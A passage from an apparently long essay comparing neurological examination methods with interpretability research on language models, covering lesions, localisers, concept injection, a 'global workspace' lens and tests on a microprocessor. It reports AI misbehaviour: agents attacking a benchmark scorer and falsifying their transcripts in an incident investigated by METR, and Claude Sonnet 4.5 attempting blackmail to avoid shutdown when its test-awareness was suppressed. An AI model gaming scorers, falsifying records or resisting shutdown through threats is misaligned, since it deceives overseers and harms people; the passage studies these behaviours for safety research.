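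When the classifier had to pick a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, with their chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. This is much closer to taking a patient's history than to localising damage. The chains of thought are like the patient's own account, and the researchers like relatives who can say what happened before the patient arrived.

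A model's account of its reasons can be wrong, but here the investigators could compare it with what the agents did. The agents worked hard to falsify their transcripts, which would have been pointless unless something was going to read them. Some also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that could only give the other agents information about the scorer. These actions fit the explanation well and are harder to dismiss than a sentence in a chain of thought.

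The history was also unreliable in places, because at least 96 transcripts contained false records of the agents' actions. The false records METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and METR noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

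The investigators could not examine the model behind the other 95% because OpenAI had shut it down. They therefore could not run the obvious confirming test, which is to repeat the benchmark in a sealed environment and truthfully tell some agents that nothing will read their transcripts. If METR is right, those agents should submit the answers they got from the shortcut and ignore the scorer.

METR explains the agents' choice of target better than their lack of restraint. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but they very rarely held back for that reason. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in certain cases, which might have made them more willing to join in, but the investigation did not cover causes in training. Similarly, a medical history can establish that a patient tripped over a rug without explaining why she falls more often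 than other people her age.

To answer that kind of question, investigators need to know how the same model normally behaves, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. A later investigation of Claude may go further. Anthropic has agreed to let METR study several incidents in which the company told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. METR will also have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it can compare Claude's behaviour during the incidents with its behaviour at other times.

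## Do recording and stimulation carry over from brains to networks?

METR's investigators could not examine the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If they had been able to run it, they could have read its activations and changed them to see the effect. Neurologists can do something similar when a patient already has electrodes in the brain or is awake during brain surgery. The methods for networks are more precise, but their results are not always easier to interpret.

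An electrode picks up voltage changes from the cells around its tip. It can follow a single neuron millisecond by millisecond, but it covers a tiny part of the brain, and surgeons place electrodes inside people's heads only for medical reasons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain without surgery. It detects changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by several seconds, and each voxel combines the effects of hundreds of thousands of neurons or more.

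Researchers can record a whole network in detail, whereas with a brain they have to choose between detail and coverage. Probes also have a counterpart in neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers to tell from a brain scan whether someone is looking at a face or a house.

### Finding the language units

The location of the language areas varies slightly from person to person, so neuroscientists often find them separately in each person. They use a functional localiser, a short experiment that compares the brain's response to two conditions and identifies the places where the responses differ most. For language areas, the person reads sentences and then strings of pronounceable nonsense, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND". Both tasks involve reading letters, but only the sentences have ordinary words and meaning. *Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* describes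 earlier work in which this contrast gave reliable results even when researchers changed the materials or the task.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same localiser to 18 language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They treated each number in the residual stream after each layer as a unit, whereas most researchers use "unit" to mean a feed-forward neuron. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 such units.

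For each unit, they calculated how much larger its activations were for sentences, relative to how much they varied:

t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(variance for sentences/240 + variance for non-words/240)

Suppose a unit averages 1.2 for sentences and 0.9 for non-words. If the standard deviation within each group is 1, t is 3.3. If the standard deviation is only 0.2, t is about 16, because the difference between the two conditions is much more consistent. The researchers ranked all the units by t and kept the top 0.125% to 1%, which is between 164 and 1,310 units in the model with 131,072.

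They then ablated these units in ten models. Without ablation, every model completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". When they ablated the top 1% of language units, Mistral-7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", whereas ablating the same number of random units did not change its answer. Ablating only the top 0.125% lowered scores on three sets of language tests by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

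The selected units also responded to new material somewhat like the brain's language areas. They were most active for sentences, less active for scrambled words or nonsense with normal grammar, and least active for scrambled nonsense. They responded less to equations and computer code than to ordinary language.

This is good evidence that the localiser finds important units, but weaker evidence that it finds a language network. The procedure always selects the top 1%, even in a model with no specialised units, so the evidence that the selected units are special has to come from the ablation. Random units are a lenient comparison because, as Qin and colleagues found, a handful of neurons can be essential to everything a model does, and a random 1% would usually miss most of them. If the localiser happens to pick such neurons, ablating them will ruin the model's language along with everything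 else.

Patients provide a stricter standard. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite studies of people with brain damage confined to the language areas who can still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. A model that writes "foolfoolfool" can't show whether it can still add 7 and 5, because it has to answer in text. A milder ablation that impaired grammar but spared arithmetic would be more convincing, especially if another ablation did the reverse.

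The localiser was less successful with other abilities. By contrasting hard problems with easy ones, the researchers found specialised units for reasoning in three of the ten models. By contrasting stories that did and didn't require readers to think about someone's beliefs, they found units for social inference in four. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) used a different comparison, with the least active units as the control, and found that ablating the units for social inference generally impaired the understanding of what speakers imply across 20 models. In people, the networks for language, reasoning and social inference recur from one brain to the next, but a researcher who finds such units in one language model can't yet assume that another will have them.

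### Stimulating a patient who can talk

From the 1930s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on awake epilepsy patients in Montreal. The brain has no pain receptors, so they needed only a local anaesthetic for the scalp. Before removing any tissue, he stimulated the surface of the brain with an electrode and noted what the patient did or reported. Surgeons still do this. If a patient repeatedly can't find the words for pictures while one spot is stimulated, the surgeon tries not to cut there. Stimulation can therefore interrupt an ability or trigger an experience, just as steering a network can remove or add a concept.

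Penfield's patients usually knew that something had been done to them. When the current moved a patient's hand, the patient would say that Penfield had moved it. Stimulating the temporal lobe sometimes made people hear music or relive a scene, but only 40 of the 520 people he tested there reported such experiences.

Other patients were wrong about whether they had moved. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven people during surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex gave them an urge to move, and a stronger current made them believe they had moved, although their muscles had not been active. Stimulating an area further forward made their limbs move without their noticing.

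### Can a model tell that someone has changed its activations?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Anthropic's models a similar question, using a form of steering he calls concept injection. To find the direction for "dust", he recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the direction at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything.

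A trial counted as a success only if the model's response was coherent, reported detecting a thought and named the right concept. The report had to come before any mention of the concept, because otherwise the model could have inferred the answer from its own text. In one failed trial, the model wrote that it detected nothing, then produced the word "amphitheaters", and only then wrote that this was odd.

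Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, and the other released models raised none either. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, but guessing could not explain the successes.

Lindsey also tested some less interesting explanations:

- The injection might simply make the model more likely to say yes. He injected the same directions while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often.
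- The model might claim to detect a thought because this gives it a reason to mention the concept. He offered another reason by asking it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.
- The model might need to know what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injected concept, so the explanation in the original prompt seems to matter a great deal.

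A model could also be influenced without reporting it. After Lindsey added the direction for "ocean", one model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The model resembles the patients whose limbs moved without their noticing. But we shouldn't compare Lindsey's 20% with Penfield's 40 in 520, because the first is a share of trials and the second a share of patients. Lindsey could also check the answers because he knew which concept he had injected, whereas Penfield didn't know in advance what the current should make someone experience.

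However, he could check only whether a model detected the injected thought and named the right concept. Opus 4.1 also described how the thought felt, writing that constellations had appeared "vividly in my processing". Patients may embellish too, but a language model has learned from many human descriptions of thoughts and feelings, so it could write such a sentence whether or not anything inside it matches the description.

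### A workspace inside Claude?

In July 2026, a larger team at Anthropic investigated which of its internal states a model can report (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The team took its predictions from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes run in the brain at once, mostly outside awareness. According to the theory, we can report a piece of information and reason with it when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's developers, questioned the team during the work. They recount in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the team's paper changed partly in response.

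The team's tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a model is disposed to say, now or later, because of its current activations. For each layer, the researchers measured how a tiny change in the activations affects the final layer, and averaged the result over later positions in the text and 1,000 prompts. Leaving out some rescaling,

J = average of (change in final layer / small change in this layer)

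word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the vector of activations at the layer, J is a table of numbers that translates h into the format of the final layer, and W is the model's own table for turning that format into token scores. For instance, if adding 0.1 along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 on average, activations that extend 2 units along that direction add 6 to the score. Averaging over many contexts separates what the model could output from what it is about to output in the current context.

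When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team then swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. They used such swaps in testing for five properties of a workspace:

| Property | Example of a test | Result |
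|---|---|---|
| Its contents can be reported | Swap the sport the model has silently chosen for another | The new item was among the five likeliest answers in 88% of trials across 14 categories |
| It can be controlled | Ask for thoughts of citrus fruit while the model copies an unrelated sentence | The lens showed "orange" |
| It is used in reasoning | Swap an unstated step, such as "spider" | The answer changed to match in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 |
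| Many processes can use it | Swap "France" for "China" before questions about capital, language and continent | Across 16 types of question, 76 of 192 swaps gave the matching answer |
| Routine processing bypasses it | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model deals with a Spanish text | The model named French as the language but continued the text in Spanish |

They also looked for three structural features. The lens gave meaningful results only from about a third of the way through the model, and in the last few layers it mostly showed the next word. About 25 words were active at once, and they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations. Later parts of the model amplified the lens's directions more than others, as one would expect if many processes read from them.

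The strength of the evidence varies. The first property follows partly from the method, since the lens is designed to find directions that affect the model's output. The fourth test failed more often than it succeeded, though doubling the strength of the swap raised the successes to 101. The fifth risks being circular, because the team can't predict which tasks will need the workspace and suggests that routine processing could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on it. The idea would be easier to test if other researchers sorted tasks into routine and flexible ones before anyone applied the lens.

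Gurnee and colleagues do not take a position on whether Claude has experiences, or claim that it has the full structure the theory ascribes to the brain. Information in the brain's workspace circulates through loops, while a transformer passes information through each layer once, and the team found no clearly separate processors competing to enter the workspace. They also warn that a harmful plan might never show up in the lens, for example if training had made the behaviour routine.

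They compare one result with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can guess where an object is but say they see nothing. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping those numbers changed the answer to 65 but not where the model broke its lines. The comparison is limited because the model could report the length when asked, while a patient with blindsight can't choose to see.

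### Naming animals

Neuropsychologists often ask patients to name as many animals as they can in a minute. People tend to name related animals together, such as farm animals and then sea creatures, and pause longer when they switch groups. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) gave this task to five open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and applied the Jacobian lens to the four that had one available.

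They compare the search for words to an animal's search for food. A bird leaves a bush when few berries remain, and a model might leave a category when few of its animals are easy to retrieve. They counted how many of the 25 strongest words in the lens were animals from the current category that the model hadn't yet named. The fewer there were, the more likely the model was to switch categories. In most of the models, this count predicted switching better than the number of all the unnamed animals left in the category. The label of the next category, such as "water", also became more active before the model switched to it.

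Leckie and colleagues then steered the models. In Gemma-2-9B, adding a general direction for switching raised the share of switches from 29% to 70%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 7%. They used random directions of the same size as a control. The Jacobian lens and steering can therefore give useful results on open models that Anthropic did not build.

The likeness to people is less certain. The researchers found that models gave lower probabilities to animals that began a new category, and compared this with people's longer pauses. But any model that predicts clustered lists well would show this. If Gemma-2-9B switches 29% of the time, it should split about 29% of the probability among all the animals outside the current category, so each will usually get very little. Leckie and colleagues leave open whether the similarities are superficial.

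### What only a network allows

A researcher can restore a language model to the same state before every trial and change only the layer, direction or strength of the stimulation. A surgeon can't return a brain to exactly the same state, because the patient gets tired and remembers the last trial. The surgeon may also have only an hour or two for testing.

Researchers can also separate parts of a signal in ways that have no equivalent in surgery. Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's direction into a part that the lens can express in words and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. When they repeated the second swap while holding the relevant words in the lens at their normal level, its effect disappeared. The remainder had therefore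 influenced the answer only by changing the levels of those words.

However, a thousand trials on copies of Claude still test only one subject. Outsiders also can't repeat them on the same model, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's parameters. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) therefore checked several claimed parallels with the brain in 17 open models, and found that some conclusions depended on the measurement method.

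### Present but unused, evoked but unnatural

The activity of LIP neurons predicted monkeys' choices well, yet silencing the area sometimes made little difference to those choices. A probe can mislead in the same way. In the experiment with the Spanish text, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whether the model was naming the language or continuing the text, but only naming the language depended on that representation. Reading the activations alone would not have revealed this difference.

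Selective units can be misleading too. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that responded to one concept, such as Paris, and then forced the most selective ones to stay active. The output got worse, but the model didn't start writing about Paris. Adding a direction that involved many units did produce text about Paris. The single neurons were also less selective than they seemed. In one model, their average responses to the concept and to other material were about 6 standard deviations apart in the examples used to choose them, but only about 2 apart in new examples.

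Stimulation can show that a system uses a signal, but only if the stimulus isn't too strong. Surgeons raise the current gradually and watch for abnormal activity that continues after the current is off, because this activity can spread and turn into a seizure. If a patient loses a word during such activity, surgeons can infer little about the tissue under the electrode. Lindsey observed a comparable breakdown, which he calls "brain damage" (the quotation marks are his). With a strong injection of "vegetables", the model stopped answering the question and wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

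Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off. As they increased the strength of steering, its specific effect first grew and then shrank as the output deteriorated. The same number can also mean different strengths in different models, so they scaled each push to the usual size of the activations:

h′ = h + c × (length of h) × d

Here d is a direction of length 1, and c is the size of the push as a fraction of the activations' length. Without this scaling, the same nominal push ranged from 12% to 27% of that length across models of different sizes. The researchers found no clear trend in ease of steering with model size when they scaled the push and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, though larger models had seemed easier to steer before.

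Steering can produce behaviour that is rare or absent otherwise, even when the text stays readable. In an example from Leckie and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B, steered against switching, named the cow and the goat four times each in one short list. Repeating an animal counts as staying in the category, so some of the fall in switching may come from the model repeating itself rather than searching more thoroughly for farm animals.

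The same doubt applies to a result with more serious implications. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials. When the team removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that the model had a harmful tendency that its recognition of the test had concealed. But the removal may also have put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Researchers could check this by removing 28 unrelated directions of similar strength. Alternatively, they could write a scenario so convincing that the words never appear in the lens, and see whether the model attempts blackmail with its activations unchanged.

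## Do these methods work on systems whose workings are known?

Nobody can look up whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a hidden tendency towards blackmail, so it is hard to know how far to trust the method that suggested it. One way to judge a method is to try it on a system people already understand. If it misses features they know the system has, its findings about a brain or a language model deserve less trust.

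### Three video games and 3,510 transistors

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tried these methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and other early home computers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) were connected. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate the chip and read or change the state of any transistor.

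Engineers understand this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the decoder switches on the arithmetic unit, whose adders are built from logic gates. Each gate computes a simple function such as "and" or "or", and consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether popular methods from neuroscience would lead someone to this description.

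They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so they studied only how the games start up. They jammed each transistor in its "on" state, one at a time, and checked whether each game could still draw its first picture:

| Effect of jamming one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
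| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The chip's transistors do simple jobs that any program can use, but someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some are Donkey Kong transistors and others are Space Invaders transistors. Suppose damage to one transistor leaves an adder's "carry" output stuck at 1. If a game adds only 1 and 1 there as it starts, the carry should be 1 anyway, and nothing goes wrong. A game that adds 1 and 0 there gets a wrong number and may crash. The damaged transistor then seems specific to the second game, although both games use it.

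Recording was no more helpful. Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a neuron firing, and plotted tuning curves, which show how the firing rate depends on some feature of the input or output. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel, but none of the five examples they show has a direct role in setting that brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. If a game shows a bright title screen and then a dark maze, any transistor that the chip uses more during the title screen will seem to respond to brightness.

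They also looked at how 64 of the transistors fired together. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent was still badly wrong about how many would fire at once. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in brains. Average activity in different parts of the chip also had rhythms that looked like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.

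Dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of many units as a mixture of a few signals, came closer. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals and compared these with 25 signals they knew the chip contained. Some of the six matched the clock that keeps the chip's parts in step, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those are real features of the chip, but finding them doesn't show what data the chip reads or what it does with that data. The match also makes the method look a little better than it is, because the researchers chose six by hand to give the most interpretable results.

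Granger causality, a method for tracing influence, gave mixed results. It tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly suggested that the registers, which hold the numbers in use, affect the accumulator, where the chip collects its results. But it missed the influence in the other direction during Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

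Even the complete wiring diagram, which made the simulation possible, did not explain the chip. Similarly, mapping all the neurons and connections of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, was not enough to describe how they produce its behaviour, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*. Engineers explain a chip by showing how small parts combine into larger ones with a definite job, but the methods that Jonas and Kording tried describe only single parts, averages or overall patterns.

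### Was the test fair?

One objection is that a chip is the wrong kind of system to test these methods on. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, points out that engineers deliberately make the levels of a computer independent, so that a programmer can write a game without thinking about transistors. As a result, single transistors have no stable relation to anything in the game. Brains and neural networks change gradually as they learn, and a change to any part has to suit the behaviour of the whole. The essay suggests that this ties their parts more closely to things in the world, which would explain why researchers find neurons that respond to a particular actress and directions in a language model that represent a particular bridge.

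This is plausible, but the essay offers it as a guess, and a learned network can mislead researchers in the same way as the chip. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University, and her colleagues found units in an image-recognition network that fired only for certain objects. Those units had nothing to do with the network's ability to identify objects, according to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*. So learning may make it easier to find units that seem meaningful, but no safer to infer what they do.

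Brains also have more redundancy than a chip in which 44% of the transistors are individually essential to all three games. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment in which researchers destroyed small groups of neurons in young zebrafish. The fish still swam, but differently, and they swam more often after damage to an area that seemed important for swimming. Such changes are more informative than a crash. But redundancy also hides what a part does, as with the backup heads in GPT-2. Jonas and Kording also lost information by recording only whether a picture appeared, whereas a neurologist would have noted what was wrong with it.

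Others might object that the damage was too small. A stroke kills millions of neurons, so the closest equivalent would be to disable the whole arithmetic unit or decoder. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling a large component, such as the separate graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they don't count that as understanding. Locating the damage is, however, a large part of a neurologist's job, so their study provides little evidence about lesions on the scale that neurologists deal with. Larger lesions also pose a problem, because a stroke may not follow the boundaries between components and may destroy half of one and a third of another.

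Researchers can also damage several small parts at once. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, ablated every unit and connection of a small network that played an arcade game, and compared ablating one element at a time with ablating several together. They argue that it is hard to learn what parts do jointly from single ablations, as with GPT-2's backup heads.

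The choice of behaviours is a more serious weakness. Starting a game involves reading, decoding, arithmetic and memory, so almost any fault can stop it. Jonas and Kording concede that damaging the chip would have been more informative if it had been repeating one arithmetic operation. They argue that neuroscientists have the same difficulty, because hardly any behaviour requires only one kind of computation. This is a good defence of the comparison with brains, but it applies less to language models, because researchers can write two prompts that differ in a single name and compare what happens inside the model. They still have to guess which operation to isolate, so they may miss one they don't know about.

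NeuWrite West proposes a better experiment. A researcher could set the inputs of one transistor and observe its output, then do the same with a few transistors to discover the gates, and then with groups of gates to discover the adders. This would probably work on the chip. A gate with two inputs has only four combinations to test, and an adder for two 8-bit numbers has 65,536, which a computer can run through quickly. The difficulty is knowing which transistors belong together, and nobody knows whether a brain has such neat groups.

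Jonas and Kording would not disagree, since they blame neuroscientists' current approaches, not the neuroscientists themselves. They also set a high standard for understanding. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) objects that a limited understanding can still be useful. Someone repairing the chip with the list of 1,560 essential transistors would know which faults stop every game, without knowing what an adder is.

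Their strongest result holds despite these objections. The methods produced brain-like findings on a system where those findings reveal very little, so the same findings in a brain or a language model can't by themselves show that we understand it.

### Good predictions from the wrong model

A neural network is a more natural place than a chip to test methods meant for brains. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that neuroscientists have little evidence that their common tools work and should try them on artificial networks, which they can observe and manipulate completely. She and David Bau, who studies the inner workings of language models, made a similar proposal in 2023. Its abstract, in Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, says the exercise would above all teach us about the tools.

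Researchers can inspect every part of a neural network without knowing how it works. Katharina Dobs and her colleagues trained a single network to recognise 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. According to The Transmitter, ablating some units impaired its recognition of faces but not objects, ablating others did the reverse, and ablating units in an early layer impaired both equally. This double dissociation is consistent with separate modules for faces and objects, but it can also arise without them. The researchers couldn't check which explanation was right, because they knew which tasks the network had learned but not how it performed them.

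Tatiana Engel studies decision-making with flexible models, which learn their own equations from recordings of neurons. Researchers usually judge such a model by how well it predicts recordings it hasn't seen. Engel and Mikhail Genkin, both then at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, tested this measure on artificial data generated from systems they had specified themselves. Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022) reports that the models that predicted best were sometimes the furthest from the true system, and could have features it lacked.

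For example, suppose the real system has two stable states and the fitted model has three. If the model hardly ever enters the third state, its predictions will be almost as good as those of the true model. With noisy data, they may even be slightly better by chance. A researcher who studied the model to learn about the system would wrongly conclude that the system has a third stable state.

One remedy was to fit models to different samples of the data and keep the features they shared, since real features, unlike noise, should recur across samples. This recovered the correct model of the artificial data. With real brain recordings, it gave similar models for each sample, which is encouraging but weaker evidence, because every sample could share the same distortion.

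The problem affects one of the oldest claims about evidence accumulation. The average firing rate of LIP neurons climbs before a decision, but a 2015 study in *Science* argued that on single trials the rate may jump instead. If a neuron jumps from 10 to 50 spikes per second at a different moment on each trial, the average across trials passes through 30, a rate at which the neuron never fires. Several years of comparing the two models did not settle which was right. Chandramouli Chandrasekaran, who works with Engel, has shown that incidental variation in the recordings can make such a comparison favour the wrong model. The models may also both be wrong, because in early results from Engel and Chandrasekaran's own work, the activity seemed neither to climb nor to jump.

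### Planting the answer

AI researchers can go further and build a network around a known mechanism. InterpBench is a collection of small networks built this way. A network's circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out its task. Each InterpBench network has a known circuit, so researchers can check whether their methods select the right one.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten of these networks to test faithfulness, the standard score for a proposed circuit. To calculate it, researchers replace the signals from everything outside the circuit with activations from another prompt, average activations or zeros, then measure how closely the output still matches that of the full network. Many automated methods for finding circuits rely on this score, so if the wrong circuits score highest, a more efficient search will still find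 the wrong circuits.

The team made rival circuits by swapping between one component and 75% of the known circuit for components outside it, so every rival was the same size as the original. They then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full network on 100 new prompts. The known circuits agreed with it at least 97.33% of the time. The table shows how often faithfulness preferred the circuit that did worse on the new prompts, with the lowest and highest rates among the ten networks:

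| Replacement for outside signals | Known circuit against a rival | One rival against another |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 0–9.3% | 0.7–16.3% |
| Average activations | 0–15.6% | 1.1–21.6% |
| Zeros | 0–77.2% | 8.4–70.2% |

Faithfulness did fairly well when the replacement activations came from another prompt. With zeros, it did worse than chance in two of the ten networks. In one of these, the wrong circuits that scored higher than the known circuit agreed with the full network 61 percentage points less often than the known circuit did, on average. This supports the objection that zero is an unnatural value, so a circuit can score well because of how it handles abnormal activations.

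The comparison somewhat favours activations from other prompts over zeros and averages, because the team also used such activations when it tested the circuits on new prompts. The test also measures only whether a circuit gives the right answers, and a circuit without the planted parts could reach them in another way. Geng and colleagues regard matching behaviour as only one requirement for recovering a mechanism.

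The problem also arose with circuits that the team hadn't made by hand. On four tasks in ordinary pretrained language models, they compared circuits found by four automated methods. Even with activations from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The researchers then restored some of the full model's signals in 100 cases where the wrong ranking had persisted. This reversed the ranking in 96 of them, so the artificial surroundings seem to be part of the cause. Because the researchers had selected these cases, the figure doesn't show what share of all such errors has this cause.

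Planted mechanisms have a drawback too. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, notes that the tasks with known circuits are relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. A method that finds these circuits might still miss the messier ones that training produces. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tries to narrow this gap with a model that learns from natural language but whose neurons are meant to be individually readable. In one example, 11 neurons on their own gave the word "eat" 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. Without those 11, the rest of the model still gave it 20%. The result is promising, but nobody planted that circuit, so there is no independent answer to check it against.

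### Which methods have passed?

Genkin and Engel's remedy has worked most clearly, though only on artificial data. Measuring faithfulness has partly worked, provided that researchers replace the missing signals with realistic ones. Tuning curves have the worst record, since they misled researchers both on the chip and in Lindsay's network. Removing one part at a time reliably shows whether a system can work without that part, but on the chip it did not show what the part was for. Dimensionality reduction found real signals on the chip but did not explain their purpose.

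*Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* tested lesion-symptom mapping on simulated patients. The researchers chose which of 41 brain areas would determine a patient's score, then applied four statistical methods to find them. They made 41 models with one critical area and 50 with two. Such tests can show which methods work best if abilities depend on one or two areas, but they are based on the assumption that abilities do.

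The language localiser still needs a test like this. AlKhamissi and colleagues had no planted language network to compare with the units it selected. A researcher could build one model that uses separate parts for grammar and arithmetic and another that uses all the same parts for both, then check whether the localiser gives different results.

The neurologist's examination has had only an easy test. Yang and colleagues could tell roughly which layer of LLaVA they had damaged, but the network they used to locate the damage had trained on thousands of examples of the same kind. In a harder test, one team would train a subtle fault, such as ignoring the word "not" in long sentences, into some copies of a model but not others. A second team, which didn't know about the fault, would then question all the copies. It would have to identify the faulty copies, describe the fault, and predict how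 those copies would answer new questions.

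## Which differences between brains and networks limit the transfer?

A difference between brains and networks limits the transfer of a neurological method only if the method relies on the thing that differs. For example, a neurologist's experience carries over from patient to patient because brains have a lot in common, which neurologists take for granted. But a team that learned to find a planted fault in one language model might be no better at finding it in another.

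### Spikes, chemistry and energy

Biological neurons fire in bursts, exchange many chemicals and work alongside other kinds of cell, which He and colleagues list among the reasons for caution about comparing brains with networks. But ablation requires only parts that a researcher can switch off and behaviour that they can measure. Estimating an integration kernel requires only the inputs and the choices, so researchers could do it for both rats and language models.

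The same brain circuit can do different jobs depending on which neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond, are present, so understanding a brain from its wiring also requires knowing its chemistry. A neural network has no such chemistry, but a different prompt can change what one of its parts does. Repeating each ablation with many prompts addresses this problem.

Energy use may have shaped the brain's layout, though it doesn't directly affect how anyone examines a system. He and colleagues describe a theory that evolution favoured modular brains partly because they use energy efficiently. A stroke destroys neighbouring tissue, so it's most informative when that tissue does related work. The neurons in a transformer layer are ordered in a list but have no location in space. Neurons next to each other in the list may have nothing in common, so ablating neurons 1 to 500 doesn't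 imitate a stroke. Some researchers have trained networks whose units have positions in space, but this doesn't help with the models people already use.

### No shared anatomy

Human brains develop according to much the same plan, so neurologists can use a map based on some patients to understand others. Nobody assigns functions to a network's neurons, so training can put the same function in different places in different models, and a map of one model may not apply to another.

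Two networks can even compute exactly the same thing with their neurons in a different order. Leaving out a constant, the feed-forward stage adds up the effects of its neurons:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here a is a neuron's activation and v is the list of weights through which it affects the residual stream. If two neurons swap places along with all their weights, the sum stays the same. The 6,400 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 XL can therefore be in any order without changing the model's answers, and the number of possible orders has more than 21,000 digits. So the label "neuron 1,203" identifies a particular neuron only within one model. Networks can also differ in more than the order of their neurons. He et al. cite vision models that behaved the same way but used different mechanisms.

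This is a serious problem for localisation and lesion-symptom mapping, because both combine evidence from many individuals. One remedy is to map each model separately, as the language localiser does. Such a map applies exactly to every copy of that model, whereas a map of one person's brain never applies exactly to another person's. The map may also remain useful after a developer trains the model further, but researchers have to check whether it does.

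Another remedy is to compare parts by what they do instead of where they are. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, measures how similarly a system responds to different inputs. For example, a brain area may respond similarly to a cat and a dog but differently to a car. A researcher can put these similarities in a table, make another table for a layer of a network, and compare the two without matching any neuron to any unit. The comparison doesn't show whether either system uses those similarities.

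### Blood vessels and types of aphasia

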